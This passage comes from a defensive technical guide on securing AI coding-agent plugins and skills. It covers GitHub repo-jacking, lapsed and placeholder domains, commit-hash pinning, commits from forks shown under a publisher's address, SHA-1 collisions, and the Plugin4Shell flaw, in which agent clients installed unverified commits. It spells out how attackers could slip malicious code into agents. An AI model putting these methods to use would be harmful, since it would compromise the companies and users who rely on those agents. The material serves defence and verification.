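Researchers have also found ways around the mechanism. PortSwigger's *Renaming accounts opened the door to hijacking* (2022) describes a bypass that the security firm Checkmarx reported in November 2021. GitHub fixed it in March 2022 and had to fix it again in May. Checkmarx found a second bypass that June. SecurityWeek describes a later one in which the attacker created the repository and renamed the account almost simultaneously. GitHub fixed all of these. The remaining exposure comes mostly from the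 many repositories that were never popular enough to qualify for protection. In June 2023, Paganini (2023) reported an estimate by the security firm Aqua that millions of GitHub repositories were probably open to takeover.

GitHub accepts this gap deliberately. It argues that retiring names inconveniences users and that an attack on a little-used repository is unlikely to do much damage. It also says that most developers get their software from package managers such as npm and PyPI, where publishing a new version requires the maintainer's login, so taking over a GitHub address isn't enough. This argument is reasonable for ordinary software libraries, but skills mostly lack the protection of a separate login because clients fetch them directly from GitHub. An attacker who wants to get into one company's finance department also needs only the skill that department uses, even if it has few other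 users.

Packagist, which distributes PHP packages, used to collect new releases from GitHub automatically. In May 2022 a security researcher took over the GitHub address hautelook/phpass, and Packagist imported the researcher's files without any login. Packagist has since fixed this weakness.

### How many skills are exposed

Holzbauer and colleagues checked the repositories behind the 238,180 distinct skills in their study. They found seven repositories that a stranger could have taken over, and 121 skills that depended on them.

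| Catalogue | Skills affected | Repositories | Most stars on one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills.sh | 77 | 5 | 48 |
| SkillsDirectory | 44 | 2 | 159 |

The researchers needed a harmless way to check whether GitHub had retired each address. They registered the abandoned account name, started to create a repository with the old name, and stopped before the last step. At that point GitHub's form shows whether the name is available, and the redirect still works because no new repository exists. The researchers then kept the account names so that nobody else could use them.

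The count of 121, about one in 2,000 of all skills, is a minimum. Registering GitHub accounts can't be automated, so the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. Many skill repositories have fewer. In a separate sample of repositories containing skills that scanners had flagged, 43.4% had no stars. The untested repositories are also the least likely to have had 100 clones in a week, so GitHub would seldom have retired their names.

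The median affected skill on Skills.sh had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The seven repositories held an average of about 17 affected skills, so a stranger who took over one address would usually have gained control of several skills. The study counted opportunities for attack and did not report that anyone had used them.

Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory are exposed because of how they deliver skills. Skills.sh requires no login from publishers. It lists a skill when someone who has usage reporting switched on downloads it with the Skills.sh command-line tool. A developer may not know their skill is listed, and would then have no reason to tell Skills.sh about a change of account name. SkillsDirectory offers downloads from its own website, but its command-line tool fetches from GitHub. ClawHub distributes files that it stores itself, so what later happens to a GitHub address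 matters much less for its users.

The researchers' protection for the seven repositories may not last. An archived 2021 version of GitHub's username policy prohibited people from holding names without using them and let the company remove or rename such accounts without notice. A publisher who renames an account and then re-registers the old name to keep strangers out could lose it under the same rule.

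AIR has published much larger figures. *Plugin4Shell*, its September 2026 report on a different flaw, includes a one-sentence summary of its earlier work on what it calls SkillJacking. According to that summary, 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. It is unclear from the summary whether AIR carried out the takeovers itself, or whether an "agent" is a machine, a user or a recorded download.

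The two sets of figures are hard to compare. AIR's average about 145 agents per skill, against a median of 25 downloads in the academic study, but a few very popular skills could account for the difference. The Hacker News (2026) advised scepticism about the 26,000 agents AIR said it reached in its June test, because the number came from AIR alone and the firm was launching a managed skill marketplace. The same caution applies to the 134,000. Either way, the takeover method is well documented, and for someone deciding about invoice-parser, whether its own address has changed hands matters more than how many others have.

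### Domains that lapse, and domains nobody registered

Domain holders lease their names and have to keep renewing them. If a holder stops paying, the name eventually becomes available again, and whoever registers it next gets the traffic from anyone still using the old address. Domains have no equivalent of GitHub's retirement rule for popular names, and some buyers look specifically for lapsed domains that still have visitors.

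The new holder also receives the domain's email. If a skill's developer used an address at that domain for their GitHub account, the new holder can request a password reset and read the message. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, should still keep them out. Without one, a developer who loses a domain can also lose a GitHub account that was never renamed or released.

Some addresses in skills never belonged to the skill's author. Developers often make up a placeholder domain for sample code and assume that it leads nowhere. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such domains in 349 agent skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. Somebody had registered the domains and was using them to send visitors to scams. The server showed the redirects only to some visitors, and Manifold saw them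 on macOS, so a reviewer who opened a link on another system might have seen nothing wrong. Authors can avoid the problem by using example.com or a name ending in .example, which nobody can register because they are reserved.

Websites that publish instructions for AI tools have a similar problem. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes research into llms.txt, a file that lists where AI systems can find a site's documentation. On 120 domains, these files referred to names that nobody had claimed. An agent could fetch such a file from the right company over an uncompromised connection, then follow it to a name that an attacker had just registered.

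### Recording permanent numbers

GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, which stays the same when the repository's name changes. A repository that a stranger creates at the old address gets a new number. GitHub therefore recommends that developers of package managers store the number and compare it later, and it publishes a short program that does so. Accounts have permanent numbers too. Anyone with GitHub's command-line tool can look up both:

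```
gh api repos/acme-labs/invoice-parser \
  --jq '.full_name, .id, .owner.id'
```

The tools team could store the answer next to the catalogue entry and run the command again before each installation or update. The two numbers respond to different events, so it's worth keeping both:

| What happened | Does the old address still work? | Repository number | Owner's account number |
|---|---|---|---|
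| Acme renamed its account | Yes, by redirect | Same | Same |
| A stranger registered the old name and recreated the repository | Yes | New | New |
| Acme transferred the repository to another account | Yes, by redirect | Same | New |
| Acme deleted the repository and made a new one | Yes | New | Same |
| Someone bought the account or stole its credentials | Yes | Same | Same |

The last row describes the main limitation. For example, the 20 repositories that the TrojanPony attacker hijacked would have kept both of their numbers. The comparison also needs a trustworthy starting point, so the phone call to Acme has to come before the first check. If a stranger had already taken over acme-labs by then, the tools team would have recorded the stranger's numbers, and every later check would have matched them.

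Within those limits, this remedy takes the least effort: it adds one request per check, and a company can adopt it without waiting for anybody else. Ideally the client would check automatically, immediately before the download, because the repository could change hands if several days passed in between.

Web domains have no permanent number, and the nearest equivalent is the creation date in the public registration record. If a domain lapses completely and someone registers it again, it gets a new creation date. A supplier that has traded under acme.example for ten years therefore shouldn't have a domain created last spring. But a domain keeps its creation date when one owner sells it to another, so the date doesn't reveal a sale.

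### Retiring names for good

The problem would be much smaller if GitHub never let anyone reuse a name, as *GitHub Shouldn't Allow Username Reuse* argued in 2018 on the developer blog Space Cat, Prince Among Thieves. The post described GitHub's first retirement rule as a welcome "half step" and proposed either permanent links to repositories or the retirement of every name under a deleted account. It also argued that reusing repository paths is a bigger problem than reusing usernames, because software downloads from a full path.

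Retiring names causes problems for honest users. In a GitHub forum thread, *Changing username case*, a user called kneasle describes changing their username and being unable to change it back because GitHub had reserved the names of their popular repositories. GitHub's support staff eventually fixed the problem. Millions of abandoned accounts also occupy short, useful names that new users want.

GitHub could avoid most of that drawback by letting only the former holder reclaim a retired name, which it could check by account number. It could also release the account name but retire every repository path that had ever existed under it. A stranger could then register acme-labs but could not recreate acme-labs/invoice-parser. That would protect a catalogue that lists individual repositories, but not a company that trusts the whole account. Only GitHub can make either change, and neither would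 affect transfers, sales or stolen credentials.

### Alerts when the owner changes

A marketplace could monitor the owner's account number for every repository it lists and warn users when that number changes. This would catch voluntary transfers, which retirement doesn't cover and which checking the repository number alone would miss.

Most alerts about a change of owner would be harmless, because companies often reorganise their accounts and maintainers often hand over projects, and people who receive many harmless alerts stop reading them. An alert also comes too late if the client has already installed the new owner's update. It would be better for the client to hold back new versions after a change of owner until somebody has repeated the identity check. For invoice-parser, this would mean checking Acme's developer page again and perhaps making another phone call, a modest amount of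 work for something that might happen once in several years.

### Hosting the files in the registry

Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory store and distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does. They also suggest wider defences, including snapshots that nobody can alter after publication. A stranger who took over acme-labs on GitHub then could not change the copy of invoice-parser that the registry had already stored. Users could also get a skill after its author had deleted the repository.

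For new versions, the benefit depends on how the registry accepts them. A registry that collected updates from GitHub automatically would repeat Packagist's mistake and make the stranger's files look more official. The registry has to require a login that stays with the original publisher, and it shouldn't tie that login to an account name that someone else can later register.

Hosting also brings back the central organisation that Zhou wanted to do without. Users would depend on the registry's staff, security and naming rules, and ClawHub's record on names and download counts shows that this is a real drawback. Hosting is probably still worthwhile for a public catalogue with tens of thousands of skills by authors its users don't know. A company with a short list of approved plugins can get much of the same protection by keeping its own copies. It can also leave the files on GitHub and pin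 the exact commit in its catalogue, which GitHub calls the simplest way to avoid repo-jacking when downloading directly from its site.

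## Pinning a plugin to a commit

A commit pin holds even if a stranger takes over acme-labs's address, because the stranger's altered files would produce a different hash.

### From a file to a commit

Git builds the hash in layers. A blob holds the bytes of one file, a tree lists the contents of one folder, and a commit records the top folder's tree, an author, a date and the commits before it.

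To name a blob, git puts a short header in front of the file's bytes and runs SHA-1, an older hash function than SHA-256, over the result. The header consists of the word "blob", a space, the file's length in bytes and a zero byte. A file containing "hello" and a newline is six bytes long, so anybody can compute its hash with or without git:

```
$ printf 'hello\n' | git hash-object --stdin
ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a

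$ printf 'blob 6\0hello\n' | sha1sum
ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a  -
```

The Git user manual warns that running `sha1sum` on a file gives a different hash from Git's, because Git also hashes a header. A reviewer who compares the two will see a mismatch even if the file is intact.

A blob doesn't include the file's name. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter of an online git guide, demonstrates this by asking readers to save the word "sweet" under any filename they like and giving them the correct hash in advance. The name is in the tree, where each entry records a file's mode (whether it is executable, for example), type, hash and name. Suppose that `vendors.md` in invoice-parser contains nothing but the "hello" line. The tree for its folder, `references`, then has one entry:

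```
100644 blob ce013625030ba8dba906f756967f9e9ca394464a    vendors.md
```

Git hashes this list in the same way, with a header that starts with "tree". The folder above has its own tree, which contains the hash of this one, and so on up to the top of the repository. A commit then records the top tree's hash along with some details about the change (the hashes here are invented):

```
tree b81d0f4c92e7a635d1c08e4f7a2b9365c0de1748
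parent 59ae07c3d81f4b26e9750a1cf3862db4170ce5a9
author Dana Reyes <dana@acme.example> 1790000000 +0000
committer Dana Reyes <dana@acme.example> 1790000000 +0000

Release 2.0.0
```

The hash of this text, again with a header, is the commit hash. If someone now changes "hello" to "Hello", a difference of one byte, the change works its way up:

| Object | Why its hash changes |
|---|---|
| `vendors.md` | Its content is different, and the hash is now `e965047ad7c57865823c7d992b1d046ea66edf78` |
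| `references` | Its tree lists the hash of `vendors.md` |
| `skills/invoice-parser` | Its tree lists the hash of `references` |
| `skills` | Its tree lists the hash of `skills/invoice-parser` |
| Top folder | Its tree lists the hash of `skills` |
| The commit | It records the top folder's hash |
| Every later commit | Each one records the hash of its parent |

SKILL.md and extract.py keep their old hashes because they did not change. But changing any file in the commit, or anything in its history, changes the 40-character commit hash, so that hash fixes the contents of the whole plugin.

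The reverse doesn't hold, because two commits can have different hashes and identical files. Boot.dev, which teaches programming, explains that the message, the author's details, the date and the parent commits all affect the result. If Acme rebuilt its repository and every commit hash changed, the tools team could still compare the files by looking at the tree hashes:

```
git rev-parse '<commit>^{tree}'                  the whole repository
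git rev-parse '<commit>:skills/invoice-parser'   only the skill's folder
```

### A branch, a tag and a hash in the same entry

The company's catalogue entry for invoice-parser so far names only a repository. The tools team can be more specific in three ways. It can name a branch:

```json
"source": {
  "source": "github",
  "repo": "acme-labs/invoice-parser",
  "ref": "main"
}
```

It can name a tag, which publishers normally use to mark a release:

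```json
"source": {
  "source": "github",
  "repo": "acme-labs/invoice-parser",
  "ref": "v2.0.0"
}
```

Or it can add a full commit hash:

```json
"source": {
  "source": "github",
  "repo": "acme-labs/invoice-parser",
  "ref": "v2.0.0",
  "sha": "3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093"
}
```

Anyone who can push to `main` can change what the next employee installs from the branch with a routine push. Changing what the tag installs means moving `v2.0.0` to another commit, which is unusual but takes one command. GitHub lets publishers lock the tags of their releases, but a catalogue entry doesn't show whether acme-labs has done so. A stranger who took over the repository's address could create their own `main` or `v2.0.0`.

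With the hash, neither acme-labs nor a stranger at its old address can substitute other files. They can make the commit unavailable, in which case the installation should fail. Only people who can edit the catalogue can still change what employees get.

In March 2025 an attacker gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that more than 23,000 repositories used with GitHub's automation service. The attacker moved most of its version tags, including old ones, to a single malicious commit. Projects that referred to the add-on by tag ran the attacker's code the next time their automation started, while projects that used the hash of an earlier commit kept running the earlier code.

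The pin has to use the complete commit hash. GitHub's pages often show only the first seven characters, which have about 268 million possible values. An ordinary computer can produce another commit with the same seven characters in minutes or less by varying something harmless, such as the commit message.

Anyone copying a commit hash by hand can also copy the wrong one if the tag is annotated. An annotated tag is a separate object that contains the tagger's name, a message and the hash of the commit it points to (youngju.dev, 2026). The tag object has its own 40-character hash, which is the one `git rev-parse v2.0.0` prints. Adding `^{commit}` to the tag name gives the commit's hash instead.

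Some developers object to pinning because it also keeps out fixes. If Acme fixes a security hole in version 2.0.1, a company pinned to 2.0.0 keeps the hole until somebody does the extra work of moving the pin. Readers also can't tell from a long hash how old the version is. Following a branch might be reasonable for a tool that Acme updates every week and that can't touch anything sensitive. But invoice-parser runs with the finance department's permissions, so an unreviewed change is probably a worse risk than a delayed fix.

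### What each client lets the catalogue fix

How a plugin can be pinned depends on the client and on where the plugin's files come from. The table compares Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in mid-2026, with Codex, as described in OpenAI's *Package your plugin*.

| Source | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue itself, from a git repository | Branch or tag | Branch or tag |
| A plugin in another git repository, or a subfolder of one | Branch, tag or full hash | Branch, tag or hash |
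| A plugin inside the catalogue's own repository | No separate pin | No separate pin |
| An npm package | Version or range | Version, range or distribution tag |
| A zip file | SHA-256 digest of the file | Not a documented source |
| The output of a local command | No pin | Not a documented source |

If an entry in Claude Code has both a ref and a hash, the hash determines which commit is installed. The client requests that commit directly from the host, and on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket the installation succeeds even if the named branch or tag no longer exists. The ref is then only a label for human readers. An entry can pair `v2.0.0` with the hash of a different commit, and the tools team shouldn't expect a warning. Some hosts, including Amazon's CodeCommit, can't deliver a commit by hash, so there the ref must exist and its history must include the commit. OpenAI presents the two fields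 as alternatives, so for Codex it's simplest to give only the hash.

For an npm package, an exact version number is a fairly good pin, because the public npm registry doesn't let publishers replace a released version. A private registry may have other rules. A range such as `^2.0.0` accepts any later release in the 2.x series. A `command` source can't be pinned, because Claude Code reruns the command once per session and installs whatever it produces.

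#### The catalogue has an address too

Claude Code fetches the catalogue and the plugin from separate places, and Anthropic says the two are "pinned independently". An employee can add the company's catalogue at a branch or tag, such as `company/claude-plugins@v2.0`, but that setting has no field for a hash. The `--ref` option in Codex's command for adding a catalogue also takes a git ref.

The hash for invoice-parser is therefore only as secure as the catalogue that holds it. Anyone who can push to the catalogue's branch can replace it, and employees will receive the new hash when their copy of the catalogue next refreshes. This is acceptable if the catalogue belongs to the company and changes need a second person's approval. The protection is weaker if a stranger maintains the catalogue, even if every entry has a full hash. For example, Anthropic pins each plugin in its community marketplace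 to a commit, and users depend on Anthropic to choose those commits well.

Plugins stored in the catalogue's repository have no other protection, because their entries contain only a path. Anyone who controls the catalogue can change their files directly.

A company that also wants to pin the catalogue can put it on each machine as a local folder, checked out at a known commit. For containers, Claude Code can read catalogues and plugins from a folder the company prepared when it built the image. Claude Code never writes to that folder or updates the catalogues in it.

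#### A version number is not a hash

Anthropic's documentation also uses "pinned" for a plugin's `version` field, which works differently. If invoice-parser's manifest gives its version as 2.0.0, Claude Code doesn't update existing installations until that value changes, but a new installation still fetches whatever the source points to that day. If acme-labs pushes new files without changing the version, employees who install before and after the push will both see version 2.0.0 but have different files.

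Also, if the tools team changes the hash but not the version, employees who already have the plugin keep the old copy. Leaving the version out avoids both problems, because Claude Code then uses the commit hash as the version. But a version in the plugin's own manifest overrides the catalogue's without a warning, so the tools team can't always leave it out.

#### Plugins that bring other plugins

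A pin on invoice-parser doesn't cover the plugins it depends on. Claude Code installs these automatically and, according to Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions*, takes the latest version unless someone has set a limit. That limit is a range of version numbers, which Claude Code looks up among the tags in the dependency's repository. Anthropic says the dependency's author creates those tags, or the catalogue's maintainer does if the dependency is inside the catalogue. A range therefore helps with compatibility but is only as secure as a tag.

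The tools team can at least control where dependencies come from. Claude Code blocks a dependency from another catalogue unless the company's own catalogue lists that catalogue as allowed. The team can then review each dependency and add a hash to its entry, as it did for invoice-parser.

#### Copilot and the skill installers

The documentation for APM, Microsoft's package manager, describes a catalogue format for GitHub's Copilot CLI that includes a repository and an optional ref. The copy published by GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, adds that APM accepts `commit` as an older name for the `sha` field. APM can therefore read a hash from such a catalogue, but that doesn't show Copilot CLI uses it. A team can test this by entering the hash of an old commit and checking which version Copilot CLI installs.

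GitHub's community collection for Copilot requires commit hashes at submission. GitHub's *Splitting ref and sha into two fields correctly for the intake form*, a 2026 change to the collection's code, gives the hash a field separate from the branch or tag and requires all 40 characters.

Many tools that install single skills offer less. The Skills.sh command-line tool uses the default branch unless the user names another. ClawHub serves numbered versions from its own storage, so users can pin a version number but not a commit. LangChain's coding agent, deepagents-code, lets users choose a branch or tag for a marketplace. According to its reference pages, it makes a shallow clone (a download of recent files without their full history) and doesn't check out a commit hash.

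An employee with one of these tools can still pin a plugin by downloading it separately, if the tool accepts local files. They clone the repository with git, run `git checkout` with the full commit hash, and install from the resulting folder. This takes a minute or two longer and works with any git host.

All these formats changed during 2026, so the current documentation is worth checking before you rely on a field. A client can also fail to enforce a correct hash in the catalogue, so the only way to be sure that the installed files match the hash is to check them.

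### Commits that only look like Acme's

A GitHub commit page can show Acme's repository address and an Acme engineer's name even if nobody at Acme has ever seen the commit. For example, a stranger might write to the tools team: "Version 2.0.0 has a bug with euro amounts. Pin this commit instead." The link begins with `github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser/commit/` and ends with a full hash, and the page shows a date in September and the name and picture of Dana Reyes, an Acme engineer.

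A commit names an author and a committer, who may differ if one developer applied another's change. Both names are free text, and whoever makes the commit can also choose both dates, so a commit made today can appear to be older than a theft of Acme's credentials. The commit hash covers these fields, so nobody can edit them afterwards without changing the hash, but a matching hash doesn't show that the names or dates were true. In the tj-actions attack, the malicious commit carried the name of Renovate, a well-known program that updates dependencies automatically.

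The address is misleading because GitHub keeps a repository and all its forks in shared storage. Without Acme's permission, the stranger can fork invoice-parser, push a malicious commit to the fork, and then open that commit under acme-labs's address by putting its hash in the link. GitHub displays a notice on that page that the commit doesn't belong to any branch of this repository and may come from a fork, but a busy reader can miss it. A client that fetches the commit by hash gets no notice and can receive the fork's files from Acme's address.

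A catalogue entry can therefore list the right repository and a complete hash and still install a stranger's code. Hash pinning makes this possible, whereas a branch or tag in acme-labs's repository can point to the fork's commit only if someone with write access puts it there.

To rule this out, the tools team should make a fresh clone of the publisher's repository and look for the commit in it:

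```
PIN=3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093

git clone https://github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser
cd invoice-parser
git rev-parse 'v2.0.0^{commit}'
git merge-base --is-ancestor $PIN origin/main && echo "in main's history"
```

An ordinary clone downloads only the history of the repository's own branches and tags, so git can't find a commit that exists only in a fork. The third command should print the same hash as the pin, and the last one confirms that the commit is in the history of the current `main`. Some publishers release older versions from a separate maintenance branch. For those, `git branch -r --contains $PIN` lists the remote branches that contain the commit. It's important not to fetch the commit by its hash first, since GitHub might supply it from the fork.

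A commit's presence in the history of `main` is slightly weaker evidence that Acme approved it than it seems. An outside contributor can propose two commits, one that adds something malicious and one that removes it. The combined change looks harmless, and if Acme merges it in the usual way, both commits become part of `main`'s history. The contributor can then recommend pinning the malicious one. Pinning a commit that Acme tagged as a release avoids this, because Acme chose that exact state of the files.

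Even a tagged commit on `main` only shows that someone with write access put it there. The TrojanPony attacker could have passed all of these checks with a stolen token. A signature could add evidence about who approved the commit, unless the attacker also had the signing key.

### How much SHA-1's weakness matters

Commit hashes still have value as pins, even though most git repositories use SHA-1, which cryptographers consider broken. The known attacks produce collisions, in which the attacker constructs two files together so that they have the same digest. To replace a file in Acme's existing commit, an attacker would need a second file that matches a digest somebody else has already fixed, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-1.

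In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, after about 2⁶³ computations. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a more flexible collision, in which the attacker can choose a different beginning for each file. They spent about $75,000 on rented graphics processors and estimated that others could do it for $45,000. Matching an existing file's digest by trial and error would take around 2¹⁶⁰ attempts, far beyond any computer.

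Collisions matter mostly if the publisher is the attacker. A dishonest acme-labs could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, show the tools team the harmless one, and later serve the malicious one under the same pin. Both files would need a stretch of odd-looking bytes, which would stand out in SKILL.md but could go unnoticed in an image or a compiled program.

Git also defends against this. Since version 2.13, released in 2017, its default version of SHA-1 has looked for traces of known collision methods and refused files that contain them. GitHub added the same kind of check that year. These checks might miss an entirely new method. But few dishonest publishers would pay for a collision when they have much cheaper options, such as a script that downloads its harmful part after the review.

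The long-term answer is SHA-256, for which nobody has found a collision. Git has supported SHA-256 repositories since 2020. Its developers stopped calling them experimental in 2023 and chose SHA-256 as the default for new repositories from version 3.0. Existing repositories aren't converted automatically, and catalogues also have to accept longer hashes. A SHA-256 commit hash has 64 characters, while Claude Code's documentation and the Copilot collection's form both specify 40. Until then, a team that doesn't want to depend on SHA-1 can record a SHA-256 fingerprint of the plugin's files next to the commit hash.

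### Choosing, recording and justifying a pin

The tools team has already established that acme-labs belongs to Acme. It can now fix the version as follows.

1. **Pick a release.** A tagged release is a better choice than the latest commit on `main`, which may be half-finished work. A release that has been out for a few weeks has given other users time to notice a problem, unless a newer one repairs a security hole.
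2. **Look for the publisher's own statement of the hash.** If Acme lists the commit for version 2.0.0 on acme.example, that links the firm to these particular files, which the earlier phone call to its support line didn't do. Many publishers don't provide this, but a customer can ask.
3. **Resolve the tag in a fresh clone.** The team runs the commands above, copies the full hash from the output and confirms that the commit is in `main`'s history. It shouldn't take the hash from an email, a chat message or the plugin's README.
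4. **Review that commit.** The reviewer checks out the hash and reads those files. GitHub's website opens on the default branch, which may have changed since the release.
5. **Enter the hash in the catalogue.** It goes in the `sha` field, with the tag in `ref` so that people can see which release it is. A second person should compare the entry with the review record before it goes live.
6. **Do the same for every dependency,** or choose a version of the plugin that has none.

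The record can be a short text file in the catalogue's repository:

```
Plugin:       invoice-parser
Repository:   github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser
GitHub IDs:   repository 700412233, owner 81520947
Release:      v2.0.0
Commit:       3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093
Tree:         b81d0f4c92e7a635d1c08e4f7a2b9365c0de1748
History:      tag matches commit; commit is in main (fresh clone, 2 Dec 2026)
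Publisher:    Acme confirmed the account by phone, 1 Dec 2026
Reviewed by:  J. Okafor, all files at this commit
Dependencies: none
Reason:       newest tagged release, ten weeks old, no open security notices
```

The last line helps when someone later asks why the company is still on 2.0.0. They can compare "It was the newest release in December and had no known problems" with the current situation. If Acme moves or rebuilds its repository and the commit hash changes, the team can use the tree hash to check whether the files are still the same.

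## Checking that the pinned commit was installed

The tools team has reviewed one commit of invoice-parser and put its full hash in the catalogue. On the employee's machine, Claude Code reads that hash, uses git to request the commit and copies the resulting files into its cache. If Claude Code doesn't check which commit it received, the employee can end up with different files even when the catalogue is correct.

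In 2026 the security firm AIR found that four popular clients (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit from git but did not confirm that the files they received belonged to it. AIR published the flaw on September 17 under the name Plugin4Shell.

### How git could deliver the wrong files

Many git commands accept a branch name, a tag or a commit hash in the same position, and git has rules for deciding which of them a given string is. A commit's hash is computed from its content, but the repository's owner chooses the branch names and can point them at any commit. The four clients passed git a string intended as a commit hash, but in some circumstances git could interpret it as a name instead and use whichever commit the owner had pointed that name at.

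The attack didn't require a second commit with the same hash, so it didn't depend on SHA-1's weaknesses. The git command finished without an error, so according to AIR the client reported a clean install at the pinned commit.

People can make the same mistake by hand. An employee who clones a repository, runs `git checkout` with the full hash and installs from the resulting folder also needs to confirm which commit that folder contains.

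### What an attacker needs

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository but doesn't need help from the marketplace's operators. The attacker could be a dishonest publisher, someone who has stolen a maintainer's credentials, or a stranger who has taken over an abandoned address.

On three of the four clients, the attack works only if the repository's host also accepts branch names that look like commit hashes. GitHub rejects them, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers are exposed, according to the German blog sakis.tech. Since invoice-parser is on GitHub, this attack wouldn't have worked on the employee's copy of Claude Code even before the fix.

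AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because someone who already has the plugin may not need to do anything to receive the wrong files. This requires automatic updating, which is on by default in Claude Code and Codex, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). With it off, the wrong files arrive only when the user installs or updates the plugin by hand. Trent recommends turning automatic updating off wherever a client's verification is incomplete. This gives the company time to check an update, but a manual update is just as vulnerable.

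AIR also says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable. That seems to be the number of people who use these clients. Far fewer must have had a plugin from a suitable host, in a repository that an attacker controlled. As of September 21, sakis.tech knew of no actual attack.

### Which clients now make the check

AIR found the flaw in May and reported it to all four vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their clients before the disclosure.

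| Client | Fixed version | Release date | What the vendor has made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | June 16, 2026 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | July 29, 2026 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | – | A statement that GitHub blocks the branch names involved |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | – | The product's retirement for most users |

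The Codex fix is better documented than the Claude Code fix. Digital Matters (2026), a technology site, compared the vendors' release notes and found nine items for Claude Code 2.1.179, covering matters such as scrolling and dropped connections. The claim that this version contains the fix therefore rests on AIR's account, which says that Anthropic confirmed the fix on June 17. The Codex change has a public record, and AIR verified the fix on August 12. However, Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026), a third-party summary, describes that release as "light internal cleanup". A company that installs only updates whose notes mention security could have skipped either release.

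The employee can run `claude --version` or `codex --version` and compare the result with the table. Most people will have updated past these versions long ago. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows Codex at 0.170.0 by November 18. The concern is machines where somebody has frozen the client at an old version, for example in a container image.

Copilot is the main unresolved case. GitHub's reply is correct about plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI describes a pinned install as immune to force-pushes and branch moves. A client can't guarantee this for every host unless it verifies which commit it checked out. Trent's account of October 26 lists no Copilot version with a fix, and GitHub doesn't appear to have released one since.

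Google told AIR on August 4 that it wouldn't patch Gemini CLI, and it now directs users to a successor, Antigravity. AIR didn't name Antigravity among the affected clients, but Antigravity may still not make the check.

Digital Matters found no vendor advisory or CVE identifier (the standard number for a publicly known flaw), and there is no sign of either since October. Many companies use scanners that look for outdated software by CVE identifier. These may not flag an old copy of Claude Code for this flaw, so somebody has to compare version numbers directly.

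### Can a marketplace close the gap?

AIR argues that a marketplace "cannot fully close this" because the client turns the pin into files. This is true for a catalogue that points to other people's repositories, since the company can publish the correct hash but can't control how each employee's client interprets it.

Listing only plugins from hosts that refuse hash-like branch names stops the attack against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, even in their old versions. AIR acknowledges this but points out that the rule effectively allows only GitHub and excludes hosts that the clients officially support. The rule also doesn't help users of Gemini CLI, where the confusion involved a different kind of name. These are serious drawbacks for a public marketplace, but a company whose approved plugins are all on GitHub already would lose almost nothing by adopting the rule.

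If a marketplace keeps its own copies of reviewed plugins to protect against repository takeovers, those copies also protect against this problem, because the publisher doesn't control their branch names. AIR says that Plugin4Shell didn't affect enterprises using the marketplace and filter it sells, so some protection outside the client is evidently possible. AIR's argument is a good reason to update the client, but AIR understates what a company can do about a client that has no update.

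### The check in order

The tools team can check the commit itself, whatever the client does. It needs a fresh clone and a few commands:

```
PIN=3f9c1e7ab2d4805c6e91f0b7d8a4c25e6b7f1093

git clone https://github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser
cd invoice-parser
git checkout --detach "$PIN^{commit}"
[ "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" ] && echo "commit matches"
git status --porcelain --ignored --ignore-submodules=none
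git submodule status --recursive
git lfs ls-files
```

1. **Resolve the pin strictly as a commit.** The suffix `^{commit}` tells git to find a commit object. Git doesn't allow a caret in a branch name, so it can't take the whole expression for a branch. A script should also reject any pin that isn't a complete hash before giving it to git.
2. **Compare the checked-out commit with the pin.** `HEAD` is git's name for the commit that the working folder is based on. The script reads it after the checkout, compares all 40 characters and stops if they differ. This is the step that the four clients left out. It belongs after every checkout, including updates that download little or nothing. Since version 0.169.0, for example, Codex can reuse git data already on the disk when it upgrades a marketplace.
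3. **Confirm that the working folder is unmodified.** `HEAD` doesn't show whether another program has edited the files since the checkout. The `git status` command above lists changed, added and ignored files, and in a clean folder it prints nothing. The `--ignored` option matters because a repository can contain a list of filenames that git normally leaves out of this report.
4. **Account for submodules and large files.** The last two commands list them, and if neither prints anything, the plugin has none. (The second requires Git LFS, an extension for large files.)
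5. **Copy the files to the install location.** The script copies them from the folder it has just checked, without downloading anything again, and leaves out git's own `.git` folder. If it copies to a temporary location first and switches over at the end, a failed installation leaves the old version in place.

Git may convert line endings when it writes text files, especially on Windows, and `git status` doesn't report this as a change. Two correct copies of the same commit can therefore contain different bytes, so the fingerprints of the installed folders may not match.

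These commands are safe only in a clone that the team made itself. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), eight flaws let git settings inside a received repository run commands through seven coding agents, and four were still unpatched at publication. An ordinary clone doesn't copy the publisher's settings, but a zip file or shared folder that includes a `.git` folder can contain them. Running `git status` there to check the files could start an attacker's program.

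### Submodules and large-file pointers

Even if the commit matches and the folder is clean, some of the plugin's files may be unchecked, because git can store a reference in place of a file or folder.

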